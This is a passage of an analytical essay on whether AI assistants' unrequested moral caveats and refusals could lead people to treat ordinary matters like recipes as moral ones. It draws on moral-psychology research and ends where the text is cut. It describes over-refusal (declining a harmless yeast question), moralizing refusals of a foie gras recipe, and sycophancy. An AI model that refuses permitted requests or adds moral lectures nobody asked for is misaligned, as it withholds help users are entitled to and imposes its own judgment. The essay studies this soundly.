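# Could Ethical Commentary from AI Assistants Moralize Ordinary Areas of Life?

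## What it means for an ordinary matter to become a moral one

AI assistants, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, are programs that answer requests in ordinary language. People use them for recipes, travel plans, letters, shopping and much else that few would call a moral matter, and the replies sometimes include a moral remark that nobody asked for. One such remark matters little by itself, but assistants hold so many conversations that the same remark can reach a great number of people. Some of them might come to treat questions of taste, habit or convenience as questions of right and wrong, and people tend to get on worse when they disagree about right and wrong than when they disagree about what to eat. No known study has measured this whole effect, from assistants' moral remarks to conflict between people. Research on parts of it exists, mostly in moral psychology, and it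 depends on distinctions that people often blur in everyday speech.

Suppose someone planning a dinner asks an assistant for a recipe with foie gras, the fattened liver of a duck or goose, which farmers usually produce by force-feeding the bird. The assistant might give only the recipe. It might give the recipe and add that foie gras is expensive, that it melts away in a lukewarm pan and that some places forbid its sale. It might give the recipe and add that force-feeding makes the birds suffer, so a mushroom parfait would be kinder. Or it might decline to help, saying that the dish depends on cruelty.

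The remark about price, pans and the law is a practical caveat, a warning about cost, safety, law or feasibility that makes no claim about right and wrong. The remark about kindness and the refusal are both ethical commentary, which means any moral caveat, unrequested moral advice or refusal explained on moral grounds in an assistant's reply. The distinction doesn't depend on tone, so a stern warning about undercooked liver is still practical and a gentle aside about the ducks is still ethical. An answer to the question "Is foie gras cruel?" is not ethical commentary, because the user asked. The term also excludes a refusal given without a reason, although the user may well guess at a moral one.

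Over-refusal, which can overlap with ethical commentary, occurs when an assistant refuses a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. For example, an assistant might refuse to tell a baker what temperature will kill yeast because the question contains the word "kill". The refusal also counts as ethical commentary only if the assistant adds a moral reason.

### Taste, custom and right and wrong

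A diner's reaction to the remark about the ducks depends on how the diner already views foie gras. *The Psychology of Moral Conviction* (Skitka, Hanson and colleagues, 2021) sets out a domain theory of attitudes, which sorts a person's views into preferences, conventions and moral imperatives according to how the person experiences them.

Preferences are matters of taste. If one guest loves foie gras and another finds it greasy, neither thinks the other is mistaken. Conventions rest on a group's norms or an authority's word, and apply only where that group or authority does. Americans, for example, think it wrong to drive on the left in the United States but acceptable in Britain. Someone who breaks a convention may be criticized or fined, but everybody can see that the rule could have been different. People see moral imperatives as applying everywhere. Someone who morally objects to force-feeding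 birds for foie gras thinks it is wrong in France too, and would still think so if every government permitted it. Anyone who disagrees then seems wrong about something important, which is why the theory ties the moral domain in particular to intolerance.

The evidence for these domains is fairly good. Children a little over three years old can already tell moral wrongs from conventional ones. Among adults, Skitka and colleagues report a pooled analysis of three studies and 21 issues, in which people with stronger moral conviction on an issue were more likely to regard their position as objectively true (a correlation of 0.50, where 1 would be a perfect match) and as valid everywhere (0.44). These correlations don't show whether making a matter moral causes it to feel like a fact. Most of this research also concerns politics rather than everyday matters such as recipes, clothes and holidays.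 Skitka and colleagues list it as an open question whether moral conviction looks the same outside politics.

The borders between domains also vary by culture. *Moralization* (Zhang, 2025), a review of the field, cites studies in which people from collectivist cultures called spitting and littering immoral, while Westerners reserved the word for clearly harmful acts such as cheating on a partner.

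The same choice can be a matter of taste for one person and of principle for another, so researchers in this tradition let people decide for themselves what is moral. Skitka and colleagues object to a study of the 2004 US presidential election in which the researchers assumed, without asking voters, that abortion and gay marriage were moral issues for them and that the Iraq war and the economy were not. Skitka and colleagues instead measure moral conviction, the degree to which a person sees an attitude as resting on core beliefs about right and wrong. Researchers name a topic and ask how much a person's feelings about it are "connected to your core moral beliefs or convictions" and "based on fundamental questions of right and wrong". Some add a question about moral principles. People answer each question on a scale from 1 (not at all) to 5 (very much). In another version, they use a nine-point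 scale to rate how far their position rests on strong personal principles, is morally correct and is a moral stance.

Half a point means less on a nine-point scale than on a five-point one, so researchers often convert results into Cohen's d. This is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely scores spread. If conviction about foie gras averaged 2.2 among people who had read a moral caveat and 2.0 among people who had not, with a standard deviation of 1, d would be 0.2, a small effect. With bell-shaped scores, a randomly chosen reader of the caveat would outscore a randomly chosen non-reader about 56 times in 100, compared with 50 if the groups did not differ.

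### Moralization and its look-alikes

Moralization is the process by which a matter gains moral significance for a person or a society. Most researchers follow the psychologist Paul Rozin, known for studies of smoking and meat-eating, who in *The Process of Moralization* (1999) described it as the conversion of preferences into values, "both in individual lives and at the level of culture". *The what, how, and why of moralization* (Rhee, Schein and Bastian, 2019) describes it more broadly as a move from lesser to greater moral significance, which includes matters that were already somewhat moral.

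Two different changes fit that description. Moral recognition is coming to see a moral side to something one had treated as a preference or habit: a diner who used to think of foie gras as rich and pricey now thinks that the treatment of the birds bears on whether to eat it. Moral amplification is the strengthening of a moral significance that a person already saw, as when a diner who always felt a slight unease comes to hold the matter as a core principle. De-moralization is the reverse process, in which a matter loses moral significance. Someone who grew up thinking gambling a sin, and now regards a lottery ticket as a waste of money, has de-moralized gambling. (Psychologists usually write the word without its hyphen, which invites confusion with loss of morale.)

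These words imply neither praise nor blame. Zhang traces abolitionism and feminism to people who framed inequality as a moral issue, and few people today would wish it had remained a matter of custom.

People most often mistake a change of moral verdict, the judgment that an act is right or wrong, for moralization. Whether an act is a moral matter at all is a separate judgment, and most opinion polls don't distinguish the two. *What Do Americans Consider Immoral?* (Evans and Corichi, 2026) draws on surveys by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, that separated them by letting people answer "morally acceptable", "morally wrong" or "not a moral issue". Some 96 percent of American adults had no moral objection to eating meat. Of all adults, 41 percent gave a moral verdict by calling it morally acceptable (Reason magazine, 2026), which leaves about 55 percent who said it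 was not a moral issue.

The two judgments can also move separately over time. According to figures from Pew Research Center (2026), the share of Americans who said homosexual behaviour was not a moral issue fell from 45 percent in 2016 to 37 percent in May 2025. Over the same period, the share who called it wrong rose from 35 to 41 percent, and the share who called it acceptable rose from 17 to 21 percent. Acceptance rose by 2017, and condemnation rose afterwards. A poll that offered only "right" and "wrong" would have missed the decline in the share who saw no moral issue.

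Judging something more harshly is different from coming to see it as a moral matter. A diner who used to think foie gras slightly wrong and now thinks it monstrous may have seen it as a moral question, to the same degree, all along. Most people would say that keeping a borrowed pen is only a little wrong but plainly a moral matter. The terminology can be confusing because some psychologists use "moral amplification" for harsher judgments, a usage that Skitka and colleagues explicitly set aside. Zhang notes that researchers often measure moralization by asking how wrong people think an act is. That rating rises when an indifferent person starts to disapprove mildly or a disapproving person starts to disapprove more strongly, but not when an indifferent person comes to see the act as a moral question and judges the act favourably.

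Strong feeling without moral content can also be mistaken for moral conviction. A cook may be certain that margarine ruins pastry, care a great deal about this and refuse to keep any in the house, without thinking that people who use margarine do wrong. Importance, certainty and centrality to a person's outlook are measures of attitude strength, and Skitka and colleagues report that they sometimes relate to other variables in the opposite direction from moral conviction. A study that found people cared more about food after talking with an assistant would therefore not show that they had moralized it.

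Some cases are hard to classify using these distinctions. Suppose a man who has eaten meat all his life without a thought reads seriously about farming and the minds of animals, and concludes that eating meat is morally fine. He still eats meat and has never condemned it, but he has gone through moral recognition because he now holds as a moral judgment what he used to hold as a habit. In Pew's terms, he has moved from "not a moral issue" to "morally acceptable". If his reading had instead persuaded him that animals raise no moral question, his answer would still be "not a moral issue", though he would now have reasons for it. People can use "morally fine" to express either conclusion, and some probably tick "morally acceptable" only because nothing about meat strikes them as wrong. The moral-conviction questions distinguish such people better because they concern what a feeling is based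 on. They don't measure whether the man is better off, since he may now understand vegetarians better or may have acquired a principle to defend against them.

Caveats that report opinion are also hard to classify. Suppose an assistant writes only that many people object to foie gras. A hostess who reads this has learned a convention, and she might stop serving the dish to guests while remaining indifferent to ducks. But on Skitka and colleagues' account, she is closer to moral conviction than someone who sees foie gras purely as a matter of taste, because she already knows that others see it as a moral issue.

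A caveat can also annoy the user and provoke reactance, which is resistance to a message that feels like a threat to one's freedom. Reactance sometimes moves people in the opposite direction from the message. The user may insist more strongly that dinner is a matter of taste, in which case the caveat has reduced moralization. Or the user may start to treat "nobody may tell me what to eat" as a principle, which Skitka and colleagues call counter-moralization. For example, someone who orders foie gras in protest has moralized it more than someone who stops ordering it because of the price.

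### How much of daily life people already see as moral

Estimates of how often moral matters come up in everyday life range from about 2 percent to almost 30, depending on what researchers count. The highest comes from *Morality in everyday life* (Hofmann, Wisneski and colleagues, 2014), a study of 1,252 adults in the United States and Canada. The researchers signalled participants on their smartphones five times a day for three days and asked whether, in the past hour, they had committed, received, witnessed or heard about a moral or immoral act. Of the 13,240 responses, 28.9 percent reported such an act, and moral acts were slightly more common than immoral ones.

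Atari, Mehl and colleagues (2023), in *The paucity of morality in everyday talk*, suspected that repeatedly asking people about moral events had inflated the earlier figure, because the questions lead people to start looking for such events. When they asked people to estimate how much of their daily conversation touched on morality, the average answer was 21.5 percent. They also used an app that had recorded short snippets of sound from 542 people at intervals through the day. Trained coders read 50,961 transcribed snippets and found moral content in 4.7 percent. A language model classified 111,886 private Facebook posts and found moral content in 2.2 percent.

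The gap is partly real, but it also reflects the different lengths of time the studies measured. Hofmann and colleagues asked about a whole hour, including things people had only heard about, while a snippet lasts moments. If each snippet had an independent 4.7 percent chance of moral content, an hour with seven snippets would contain at least one moral snippet about 29 percent of the time. Moral talk surely clusters, so this calculation overstates the agreement, but the two numbers conflict less than they seem to. Atari and colleagues also point out that people don't say everything they think. Their recordings came from convenience samples, including breast cancer patients with their partners and adults who had recently separated, so the 4.7 percent is a rough figure for Americans and can't be generalized to other populations.

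Half of the moral events that people reported in the study by Hofmann and colleagues concerned care or harm, followed by fairness at 14 percent and honesty at 13 percent. Self-discipline accounted for under 4 percent. *A large-scale investigation of everyday moral dilemmas* likewise describes such dilemmas as clashes of values and of obligations between people. These findings suggest that everyday morality is mostly about how people treat one another, and rarely about what to cook or wear.

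Surveys on particular behaviours suggest the same thing. The percentages below are for American adults in spring 2025. Those for wealth and meat come from Reason, and the rest come from Evans and Corichi. The 55 percent for meat is the remainder after the 41 percent who found it acceptable.

| Behaviour | Morally wrong | Morally acceptable | Not a moral issue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Married people having an affair | 90 | 2 | 7 |
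| Viewing pornography | 52 | 15 | 32 |
| Having an abortion | 47 | 21 | 31 |
| Gambling | 29 | 20 | 50 |
| Using marijuana | 23 | 24 | 52 |
| Being extremely rich | 18 | 18 | 63 |
| Using contraceptives | 8 | 40 | 51 |
| Eating meat | 4 | 41 | about 55 |

Evans and Corichi explain that Pew chose behaviours that people debate in moral terms at least some of the time, and left out things like asking for directions. Even among the behaviours Pew chose, half or more of Americans said that gambling, using marijuana, using contraception, being very rich and eating meat were each not a moral issue. The share is presumably higher still for most of what people ask assistants about, so a large part of life could still be moralized.

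How much an ethical comment moralizes a topic depends on the country, and assistants serve many countries at once. In Pew Research Center's *In 25-Country Survey, Americans Especially Likely To View Fellow Citizens as Morally Bad* (2026), 89 percent of adults in Indonesia and 71 percent in Italy called gambling morally wrong, while 43 percent in Australia said it was not a moral issue. A moral caveat in an answer about poker odds would repeat a common view in Indonesia but might introduce a new concern to some users in Australia.

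### The argument in five links

The worry about assistants is a chain of claims, and each link needs its own evidence.

1. People meet the commentary. To establish this, researchers have to count moral remarks in real conversations about ordinary things, and keep them apart from practical caveats and bare refusals. Some habits of assistants work against the link. Sycophancy is an assistant's tendency to agree with or approve of the user more than the case warrants, and a user who hears what a splendid menu it is will hear little about the ducks.

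2. They take it in. Users may skip the remark, or discount it because a machine wrote it, or resent it. The evidence needed here concerns attention, trust and reactance.

3. It changes what they count as moral. Only an experiment that assigns the commentary at random can show this well, and it has to measure recognition or conviction as well as the verdict. Timing matters too. An experimenter who shows people a moral caveat and asks a minute later whether the topic is a moral one has half supplied the answer.

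4. The change lasts and spreads. A shift that fades by the next meal would hardly alter a society. Researchers would have to return to the same people after weeks or months, and find out whether they carry the new view to other topics or pass it on to other people.

5. It lowers tolerance. This could mean less patience with people who eat foie gras, or it could mean more affective polarization, which is dislike and distrust of people on the other political side, as distinct from disagreement with their policies. Either can happen without the other, so each needs its own measure.

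Strong evidence for one link doesn't establish another. Surveys have found that people with firm moral convictions keep their distance from those who disagree, but they don't measure whether an assistant gave anyone a conviction. Experiments show that words and pictures can moralize an issue, but the messages they used were long or graphic, and a single sentence under a recipe may not have the same effect.

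Each step also affects fewer readers than the one before. Suppose that one reader in ten took the remark about the ducks seriously, that one in ten of those came to see foie gras as a moral matter, and that one in ten of those still saw it that way a month later. With these invented numbers, only 0.1 percent of a million readers would change their minds lastingly, but that is still a thousand people. Regular users may meet dozens of such remarks on different subjects, and the total effect then depends heavily on whether later remarks add to the effect of earlier ones or people merely learn to skip them.

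## What theories of moralization predict about brief, repeated comments

Whether repeating a moral remark adds to its effect depends on how moralization happens, and psychologists have several competing theories about that. They developed these theories mainly to explain why Americans turned against smoking and why some people give up meat, so any prediction about an AI assistant's ethical comments is an inference.

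### Smoking, meat and the limits of surveys

Rozin's main example was cigarette smoking. *Understanding the Process of Moralization* (Feinberg, Kovacheff and colleagues, 2019) describes a survey he and a colleague published in 1999, in which Americans who felt disgust at smoking were especially likely to call it immoral. Disgust predicted this judgment better than the belief that smoking is harmful, although people who thought secondhand smoke was dangerous also seemed more likely to condemn smoking.

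Vegetarians allow a neater comparison because people can avoid the same food for different reasons. In *Moralization and Becoming a Vegetarian*, Rozin, Markwith and Stoess (1997) reported a 1987 survey advertised on a university campus and in a natural-food shop. After excluding people who kept kosher, they had questionnaires from about a hundred people who avoided meat or ate it reluctantly. Each rated 20 possible reasons for avoiding meat and marked which had come first. Thirty-six had started with moral or ecological reasons but no health reasons, and 26 with health reasons but no moral or ecological ones.

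The moral group found meat much more disgusting than the health group did, with a Cohen's d of about 0.9. One question asked how much they would still like a favourite soup if a drop of meat broth, too small to taste, fell into it. The moral group also refused more kinds of animal food and had more reasons for doing so, including some unrelated to morals or health. But they disliked the taste, smell, texture and look of meat no more than the health group did, which surprised the researchers.

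Rozin and colleagues regarded the disgust as a consequence of moralization, while in some later theories it is a cause. The survey results are consistent with both, since participants were surveyed only once, after they had already changed. Squeamish people may also have been more open to moral arguments about meat in the first place. Participants also had to recall their first reason for avoiding meat, and committed vegetarians may remember it as more noble than it was. Rozin and colleagues said they were not trying to explain the mechanism. The triggers they suggested, based on interviews and observation, ranged from watching a slaughter to reading a book about animal rights, all of which are much more substantial than a passing remark.

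The history of smoking gives a rough idea of what moral comment can do by itself, because Americans heard smoking condemned long before they had good evidence that it was harmful. *The Cigarette, Risk, and American Culture* (Brandt, 1990) describes a crusade early in the twentieth century in which the carmaker Henry Ford paid for a journal called "The Case Against the Little White Slaver" and warned that almost every criminal was an inveterate smoker. By the First World War, about thirteen states had banned or regulated the sale of cigarettes. Consumption still rose from 49 cigarettes per person in 1900 to 4,318 in 1965. Smoking declined after large studies in the 1950s had linked it to lung cancer and the US Surgeon General had endorsed their findings in 1964. The share of American adults who smoked fell from about 42 percent at that time to 26 percent in 1989.

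This doesn't show that moral comment has no effect. Consumption figures measure what people do rather than what they believe is wrong, and many smokers may have considered their habit a vice. The crusaders also combined medical claims with moral ones, so their campaigns don't isolate the effect of moral comment.

The evidence about smokers' own health can't explain the whole change either, since someone who harms only himself may seem foolish rather than wicked. Rozin and colleagues stress the debate over secondhand smoke, which presented nonsmokers as victims and gave governments and employers grounds to restrict smoking. *A Historical Review of Efforts to Reduce Smoking in the United States* follows a similar order, from medical warnings to the Surgeon General's report and then to nonsmokers' rights. Stigma probably helped too, since people moralize a habit more readily if they associate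 it with a group they already look down on, or with harm to children, according to *The Process of Moralization*. *Does Moralization Motivate Smokers to Quit?* describes Denmark as lenient about smoking, though the medical facts are the same there as in the United States, so those facts alone can't determine whether people moralize smoking.

None of these works estimates how much comment, evidence, law and stigma each contributed to the change, and the four overlapped so much that a historical narrative could hardly separate them. The history does suggest that moral comment far more forceful than any assistant's caveat failed to stop the rise of smoking, and that smoking declined when critics could point to evidence and a visible victim.

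### What one caveat should do

Someone thinking about dinner might ask an AI assistant for a foie gras recipe and find below it one calm, unrequested sentence about how force-feeding makes the birds suffer.

Rozin suggested that people often moralize through what he called moral piggybacking, in which they learn something that connects a neutral matter to a principle they already hold. For example, someone who thinks cruelty to animals is wrong can come to object to foie gras after learning how farmers fatten geese, without adopting any new values. On this account, one sentence can be enough, even in a calm tone, but only if the diner holds the principle, didn't already know the fact, and connects the two. A vaguer caveat, such as advice to "consider the ethical side", should have no effect because it doesn't connect the dish to any principle.

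Moral shock is the hypothesis that a strongly emotional encounter makes people see an issue as moral, as Wisneski and Skitka found with graphic photographs of aborted fetuses. The emotion apparently has to be about the issue itself. *Attitude Moralization* (Skitka, Wisneski and Brandt, 2018) describes a survey that questioned the same American voters twice before the 2012 presidential election. Voters' hostility towards the candidate they opposed predicted a rise in their moral conviction about that candidate, but feelings about one candidate didn't predict conviction about the other. If a diner asks an assistant about foie gras, a calm sentence about the ducks arouses little feeling, so the hypothesis predicts almost no effect. If the sentence does make the diner angry, the anger is probably at the assistant, and the diner would then be more likely to moralize preaching by assistants than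 foie gras.

According to the psychologists Kurt Gray and Chelsea Schein's theory of dyadic morality, people moralize a matter to the extent that they sense in it a dyad, or pair, of someone who does harm and someone who suffers it. They sense this quickly and intuitively, without needing an argument. The caveat about force-feeding points to a farmer and a suffering bird in a few words, so dyadic morality predicts a larger effect from it than the other theories do.

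The theory also implies that a caveat can moralize without any moral language. A practical warning that undercooked liver could make the guests ill involves potential victims, so it might moralize careless cooking more than a remark about ethics in which nobody suffers.

Feinberg and colleagues combined several of these ideas in their push-pull model. Something morally evocative, such as a video, a political speech or a personal conversation, stirs moral feelings and thoughts that push people towards moralizing an activity. Other forces pull them back: they enjoy the activity, want to fit in with friends who enjoy it, and find reasons to carry on, such as that eating meat is natural. They may also feel reactance. The balance of these forces determines how much moral significance each person gives the activity, from none to a great deal.

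One mild sentence pushes the diner weakly, while a dinner already planned, with guests on their way, pulls fairly strongly the other way. Feinberg and colleagues expect the most reactance when a message is obviously meant to change people and changing would take away a lot of their freedom. The caveat is obviously enough meant to do that, but it threatens only one dish. The model therefore predicts a small effect that could go in either direction.

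### Why the starting point may matter

Skitka and colleagues argue that the way moralization happens depends on how a person saw the matter beforehand. Their domain model of moralization extends the sorting of attitudes into preferences, conventions and moral imperatives. Someone who holds a preference has to go through moral recognition before moral amplification, while someone who holds a convention or a weak moral view needs only amplification.

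The difference in effort comes from a distinction in persuasion research between two ways people can change their minds. They can take a central route, thinking through what a message says, or a peripheral route, responding to a surface cue without much thought. A diner who regards foie gras purely as a pleasure has no moral thought about it to strengthen. The diner has to form one by noticing that the dish involves suffering and connecting this to something they already believe, while wanting to go on enjoying the dish. Skitka and colleagues expect this to require the central route, with repeated, detailed messages and a good deal of thinking. They doubt that a shock alone would be enough.

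A diner who feels slightly uneasy, or knows that other people object, already has the moral thought. A brief but vivid experience can then strengthen it without much reflection. Skitka and colleagues expect pleasure to be a weaker barrier to moralization for such people, because they are less attached to the pleasure. Group loyalty may be a stronger barrier, and pressure is more likely to make them moralize the opposite position.

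The domain model reconciles two sets of findings. In studies of meat and smoking, deliberation and perceived harm mattered, while in studies of abortion and presidential candidates, emotion mattered and judgments of harm did not. Skitka and colleagues noted that only 31 percent of Americans said abortion was not a moral issue, whereas about 2 to 6 percent were vegetarians. They concluded that the meat studies had probably measured recognition and the abortion studies amplification.

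This is plausible, but those findings can't also test the model, because Skitka and colleagues designed it to fit them. They also say that whether recognition and amplification are different processes is an open question. The number of vegetarians is also a poor guide to how many people see eating meat as a moral issue. In the Pew figures, 45 percent of Americans made a moral judgment about it.

The domain model predicts that one caveat will have almost no effect on a diner who sees food only as a pleasure, because the caveat is too short and the diner is focused on the recipe. An uneasy diner might respond more, but the quick effect that Skitka and colleagues cite came from graphic pictures, which are very different from a polite sentence.

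### The same caveat hundreds of times

If moralization works by piggybacking, repeating a caveat adds nothing once the reader has made the connection. Repetition can still help reach inattentive readers. Suppose a user takes in one caveat in fifty. If each occasion were independent, the chance of taking in at least one out of a hundred would be 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87 percent. But a user who has learned to skip the last paragraph will keep skipping it, so the occasions are not independent and the true figure is lower. Caveats on different subjects would also offer new connections, perhaps between leather shoes and animals or between cheap shirts and factory workers.

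If one calm sentence arouses no feeling, the theory of moral shock gives no reason to expect much from a hundred. Dyadic morality gives more reason, because it ties moral conviction to how strongly people associate a matter with harm, and associations generally strengthen when two things repeatedly appear together. On that reasoning, a user who repeatedly reads about suffering birds next to recipes for foie gras should come to sense harm in the dish more readily. The theory doesn't predict how fast this would happen or where it would stop.

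Feinberg and colleagues are more explicit about repetition. In their model, each new evocative message, or even a reminder that the issue is a moral one, restarts the process of push and pull from wherever the person's attitude last settled. Small effects can therefore add up. If each caveat raised a user's moral conviction by 0.002 points on a five-point scale, 200 caveats would raise it by 0.4 points, which an experimenter could easily detect. If reactance slightly outweighed the push each time, the same 200 caveats could lower it by 0.4 points. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why an experiment with a single caveat could miss an effect that matters, or fail to reveal its direction.

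The result would be very different if users habituated to the caveats, responding less as they got used to them. If each caveat had nine tenths of the effect of the one before, the total could never exceed ten times the first effect. With a first effect of 0.002 points, the total could not exceed 0.02 points, however many recipes the user asked for.

Feinberg and colleagues thought it unlikely that their participants had got used to the messages about meat, because moralization rose in a straight line. That is weak evidence about assistants, which might attach nearly the same sentence to every recipe for years. The participants watched different videos in only three sessions, and the researchers fitted the line only to people they had already grouped together because their scores rose.

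The domain model suggests that short caveats might make later moralization easier, even if they don't moralize anything themselves. Hundreds of them provide repetition but not the detail that moral recognition is supposed to need, so they might never lead a person who sees foie gras as a pleasure to moralize it. But that person would learn that many people object to it, and so would no longer have to start from moral recognition. A vivid documentary that would have had little effect before might then have a quick one. Skitka and colleagues don't discuss this case, but it follows from their model. The effect would be hard to detect, because a researcher who measured moral conviction straight after the caveats would find no change and might conclude that the caveats had no effect.

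If one caveat does persuade a person to see something as a moral matter, they may begin to moralize related things without further comment from an assistant. Rozin and colleagues argued that people who hold a moral position look for more reasons to support it and try to make the rest of their behaviour consistent with it. The moral vegetarians they studied did have more reasons and wider prohibitions. Similarly, a diner who gave up foie gras on principle might start to wonder about veal, even though no assistant had mentioned it.

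### When the assistant refuses

A refusal leaves the diner without the recipe. It also implies that somebody has decided the request is unacceptable, so it can signal a social norm even if it contains no argument.

Feinberg and colleagues speculate that refusals help moral views spread between people. A guest who declines to share a meat dish may offend the other guests but also makes them curious, and those close to the guest find the gesture hard to dismiss. Some of them adopt the guest's view and influence others in turn. Eventually so many people may see the issue as moral that the rest go along to fit in. This account relies on closeness, which most people presumably don't feel towards an AI assistant that refuses to give them a recipe. But an assistant can refuse far more people than a dinner guest can, in thousands of kitchens on the same evening. Users who met the same refusal everywhere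 might reasonably take it as a sign of what respectable people think.

On the domain model, users would learn a convention from a refusal. A diner refused a foie gras recipe would learn that the company running the assistant doesn't allow help with it, and would look up the recipe elsewhere. Moral convictions depend less on authority. When the US Supreme Court let states decide whether to legalize physician-assisted suicide, people with strong moral convictions on the question judged the ruling by whether it matched their own view, however legitimate they had thought the court beforehand. If people judge even the Supreme Court this way, a recipe assistant is unlikely to shift a firm conviction. Refusals should matter most to people with weak moral views or none, and those with none would probably just learn that there is a rule.

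According to dyadic morality, the effect of a refusal depends on whether the user can see a victim. A refusal to help with foie gras gives the user one by mentioning the birds. If it gives no reason, the user has to guess, which is easy for anyone who knows how foie gras is made. A baker who is refused help with killing yeast will look for a victim and find none, so that kind of over-refusal should moralize nothing. The push-pull model predicts more reactance to any of these refusals than to a caveat, because a refusal takes an option away while a caveat only comments on it.

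Zhang faults the push-pull model, and the two-stage account by Rhee and colleagues, for neglecting society at large. Zhang's integrated model adds inequality, culture and major crises to the thoughts and feelings of individuals. Zhang proposes that these social forces lead people to moralize things mainly by making them feel threatened. After the outbreak of COVID-19, for example, people began to treat masks and social distancing as moral matters. A remark about ducks poses little threat, so the model would give it less weight than a caveat about something that already alarmed people, such as a remark about flying during a summer of forest fires.

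The review, which Zhang published in *Advances in Psychological Science* in 2026, also proposes research on how people moralize AI itself. Zhang suggests studying whether people hold AI systems responsible for decisions or think they deserve care, and whether blaming a machine makes people hold its makers less responsible. Zhang also wants to know why people object to AI on moral grounds and think less of colleagues who use it. In one study that Zhang cites, more than 60 percent of people who resisted AI gave moral reasons. Zhang doesn't ask whether an assistant's remarks could lead people to moralize something else, such as what they eat.

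### Where the theories disagree

Dyadic morality and the domain model make different predictions about people who had seen the matter as only a preference. An experimenter could test the two predictions against each other with fairly simple comparisons.

| Comparison | Prediction from dyadic morality | Prediction from the domain model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One caveat about suffering birds, shown to people who see only a pleasure and to people who are already uneasy | Both groups moralize if they sense harm | The uneasy group may respond; the other group barely changes |
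| The same caveat, read with full attention or while memorizing a number | Distraction makes little difference, because people sense harm intuitively | Distraction prevents recognition in people who see only a pleasure |
| A practical caveat about illness among guests, compared with one about price | The caveat about illness moralizes careless cooking | One sentence of either kind does little for people who had no moral view |

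Some evidence favours dyadic morality. Psychology in Action's *When Health Becomes a Moral Issue* summarizes five online studies with more than 2,000 American adults. In one experiment, people first rated their moral attitudes to sleep aids such as melatonin. Some then read that sleep aids increase traffic deaths by making drivers drowsy, and others that they reduce traffic deaths by improving sleep. Both groups moralized sleep aids more afterwards, with the first group seeing their use as wrong and the second seeing it as praiseworthy.

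Few people probably had strong moral views on melatonin beforehand, so this looks like recognition without a long campaign. A defender of the domain model could reply that the participants read attentively because that was their task, and that news of traffic deaths is the kind of information about harm that recognition requires. The experiment doesn't show what would happen if people came across the same facts in passing while asking how to get over jet lag.

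The role of disgust is also in dispute. In another of the five studies, people read about someone who attended a public event while ill. They judged this most immoral when the illness was contagious, and visible symptoms alone did not have the same effect. But this result concerns a moral verdict rather than moralization. In the abortion experiments, disgust explained the rise in moral conviction and perceived harm did not. Skitka, Wisneski and Brandt count this against harm-based theories. They concede that they asked people in their studies for considered judgments of harm, whereas dyadic morality is about intuitions, so the two sides have partly measured different things.

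The push-pull model and the domain model differ on reactance. Feinberg and colleagues treat it as a fall in moralization, while Skitka and colleagues expect that it can produce counter-moralization, especially in people who already had a weak moral view. A study that measured only how wrong people think foie gras is would find lower scores in both cases. To tell them apart, researchers would have to measure moral conviction separately and find out how the same people saw the dish before the first caveat.

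## Experiments on what makes people see an issue as moral

Psychologists have tried to moralize several issues, including surveillance technology and meat, by giving people arguments, videos, photographs or news stories. None of these messages came from an AI assistant. But most of the experiments measured moral conviction directly, so they give some idea of how much a message can change what people see as a moral issue, and what kind of message it takes.

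### The same warning in moral and practical terms

*Moral frames are persuasive and moralize attitudes* (Kodapanakkal, Brandt and colleagues, 2022) reports the most useful experiments, in which researchers tried to turn American adults against new technologies. The first experiment, with 2,151 people, was about technology that police and governments use to watch for crime. The second and third, with 1,590 and 1,015 people, were about algorithms that help companies decide whom to hire.

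In the first two experiments, participants read a neutral description of the technology, which explained who used it and what it did without mentioning benefits or drawbacks. They then rated their support for it and answered two moral-conviction questions on a scale from 1 to 7. A week later, the researchers randomly assigned them to different messages. The control group read the neutral description again, and everyone else read it followed by some drawbacks and a factual example.

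Some people read about moral drawbacks: that surveillance could harm people through misuse, that it intruded on their freedom, or that hiring algorithms were biased and harmful. Others read about practical drawbacks, high cost and inefficiency. Everyone then answered the same questions as before. The third experiment reused the hiring messages but questioned people only once, after they had read them.

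The table gives the results as Cohen's d, always in comparison with the neutral description.

| Experiment | Drawbacks in the message | Support for the technology | Moral conviction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Surveillance | Harm | −0.44 | +0.24 |
| 1. Surveillance | Loss of liberty | −0.42 | +0.16 |
| 1. Surveillance | Cost and inefficiency | −0.43 | −0.10 |
| 2. Hiring | Harm and unfairness | −0.44 | +0.22 |
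| 2. Hiring | Cost and inefficiency | −0.46 | −0.15 |
| 3. Hiring | Harm and unfairness | −0.78 | +0.55 |
| 3. Hiring | Cost and inefficiency | −0.67 | −0.20 |

Moral and practical messages persuaded people about equally well, but moral messages strengthened people's moral conviction about the technologies, while practical messages weakened it. The largest effect of a moral message was 0.55, which means that a randomly chosen reader of that message would have stronger moral conviction than a randomly chosen reader of the neutral message about 65% of the time. The practical messages had smaller effects, and the drop of 0.10 in the first experiment was only marginally significant (p = 0.08).

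The moral message had more than twice as large an effect in the third experiment as in the second, and the reason isn't clear. Participants in the second experiment had answered the moral-conviction questions a week earlier, and some may have stayed close to their first answers. If so, the smaller figures may better reflect the effect on people who have already thought about an issue, and the larger figure the effect on people who are forming a view as they read.

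The practical message in the third experiment also made people more certain of their position and more extreme in it, even as their moral conviction fell. This supports the claim that moral conviction is different from holding a strong opinion.

Kodapanakkal and colleagues also tested whether moral messages made people less willing to compromise. In the third experiment, participants played a negotiation game for real money. The researchers told them that their opponent held the opposite view of the hiring algorithm. Each participant chose one of six policies, from using the algorithm fully to not using it at all. The two players would reach a deal only if they picked the same policy, and a policy closer to the opponent's view gave the opponent a larger share of the payoff.

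People who had read the moral message offered their opponents less than people who had read the neutral description (d = −0.16). They also more strongly supported an imaginary mayoral candidate who shared their view and refused to negotiate over it. The practical message made no significant difference in the game (d = −0.06), so lowering moral conviction a little didn't make people noticeably more flexible. The moral message had also made the issue more important and more central to people, so the experiment can't establish that moral conviction alone made them less willing to compromise.

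Emotion may explain part of the difference between the messages. In both hiring experiments, the moral message made people angrier and more disgusted than the neutral one, while the practical message did neither. The practical message made them think more about cost, and people who thought more about cost had weaker moral conviction. These links are correlations that the researchers explored after finding the main effects.

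The first experiment was also exploratory. Kodapanakkal and colleagues had expected people to respond best to arguments that matched their own moral concerns, but found no sign of this. They then predicted the opposite effects on moral conviction, preregistered that prediction before collecting more data, and confirmed it twice.

### What this implies for practical caveats

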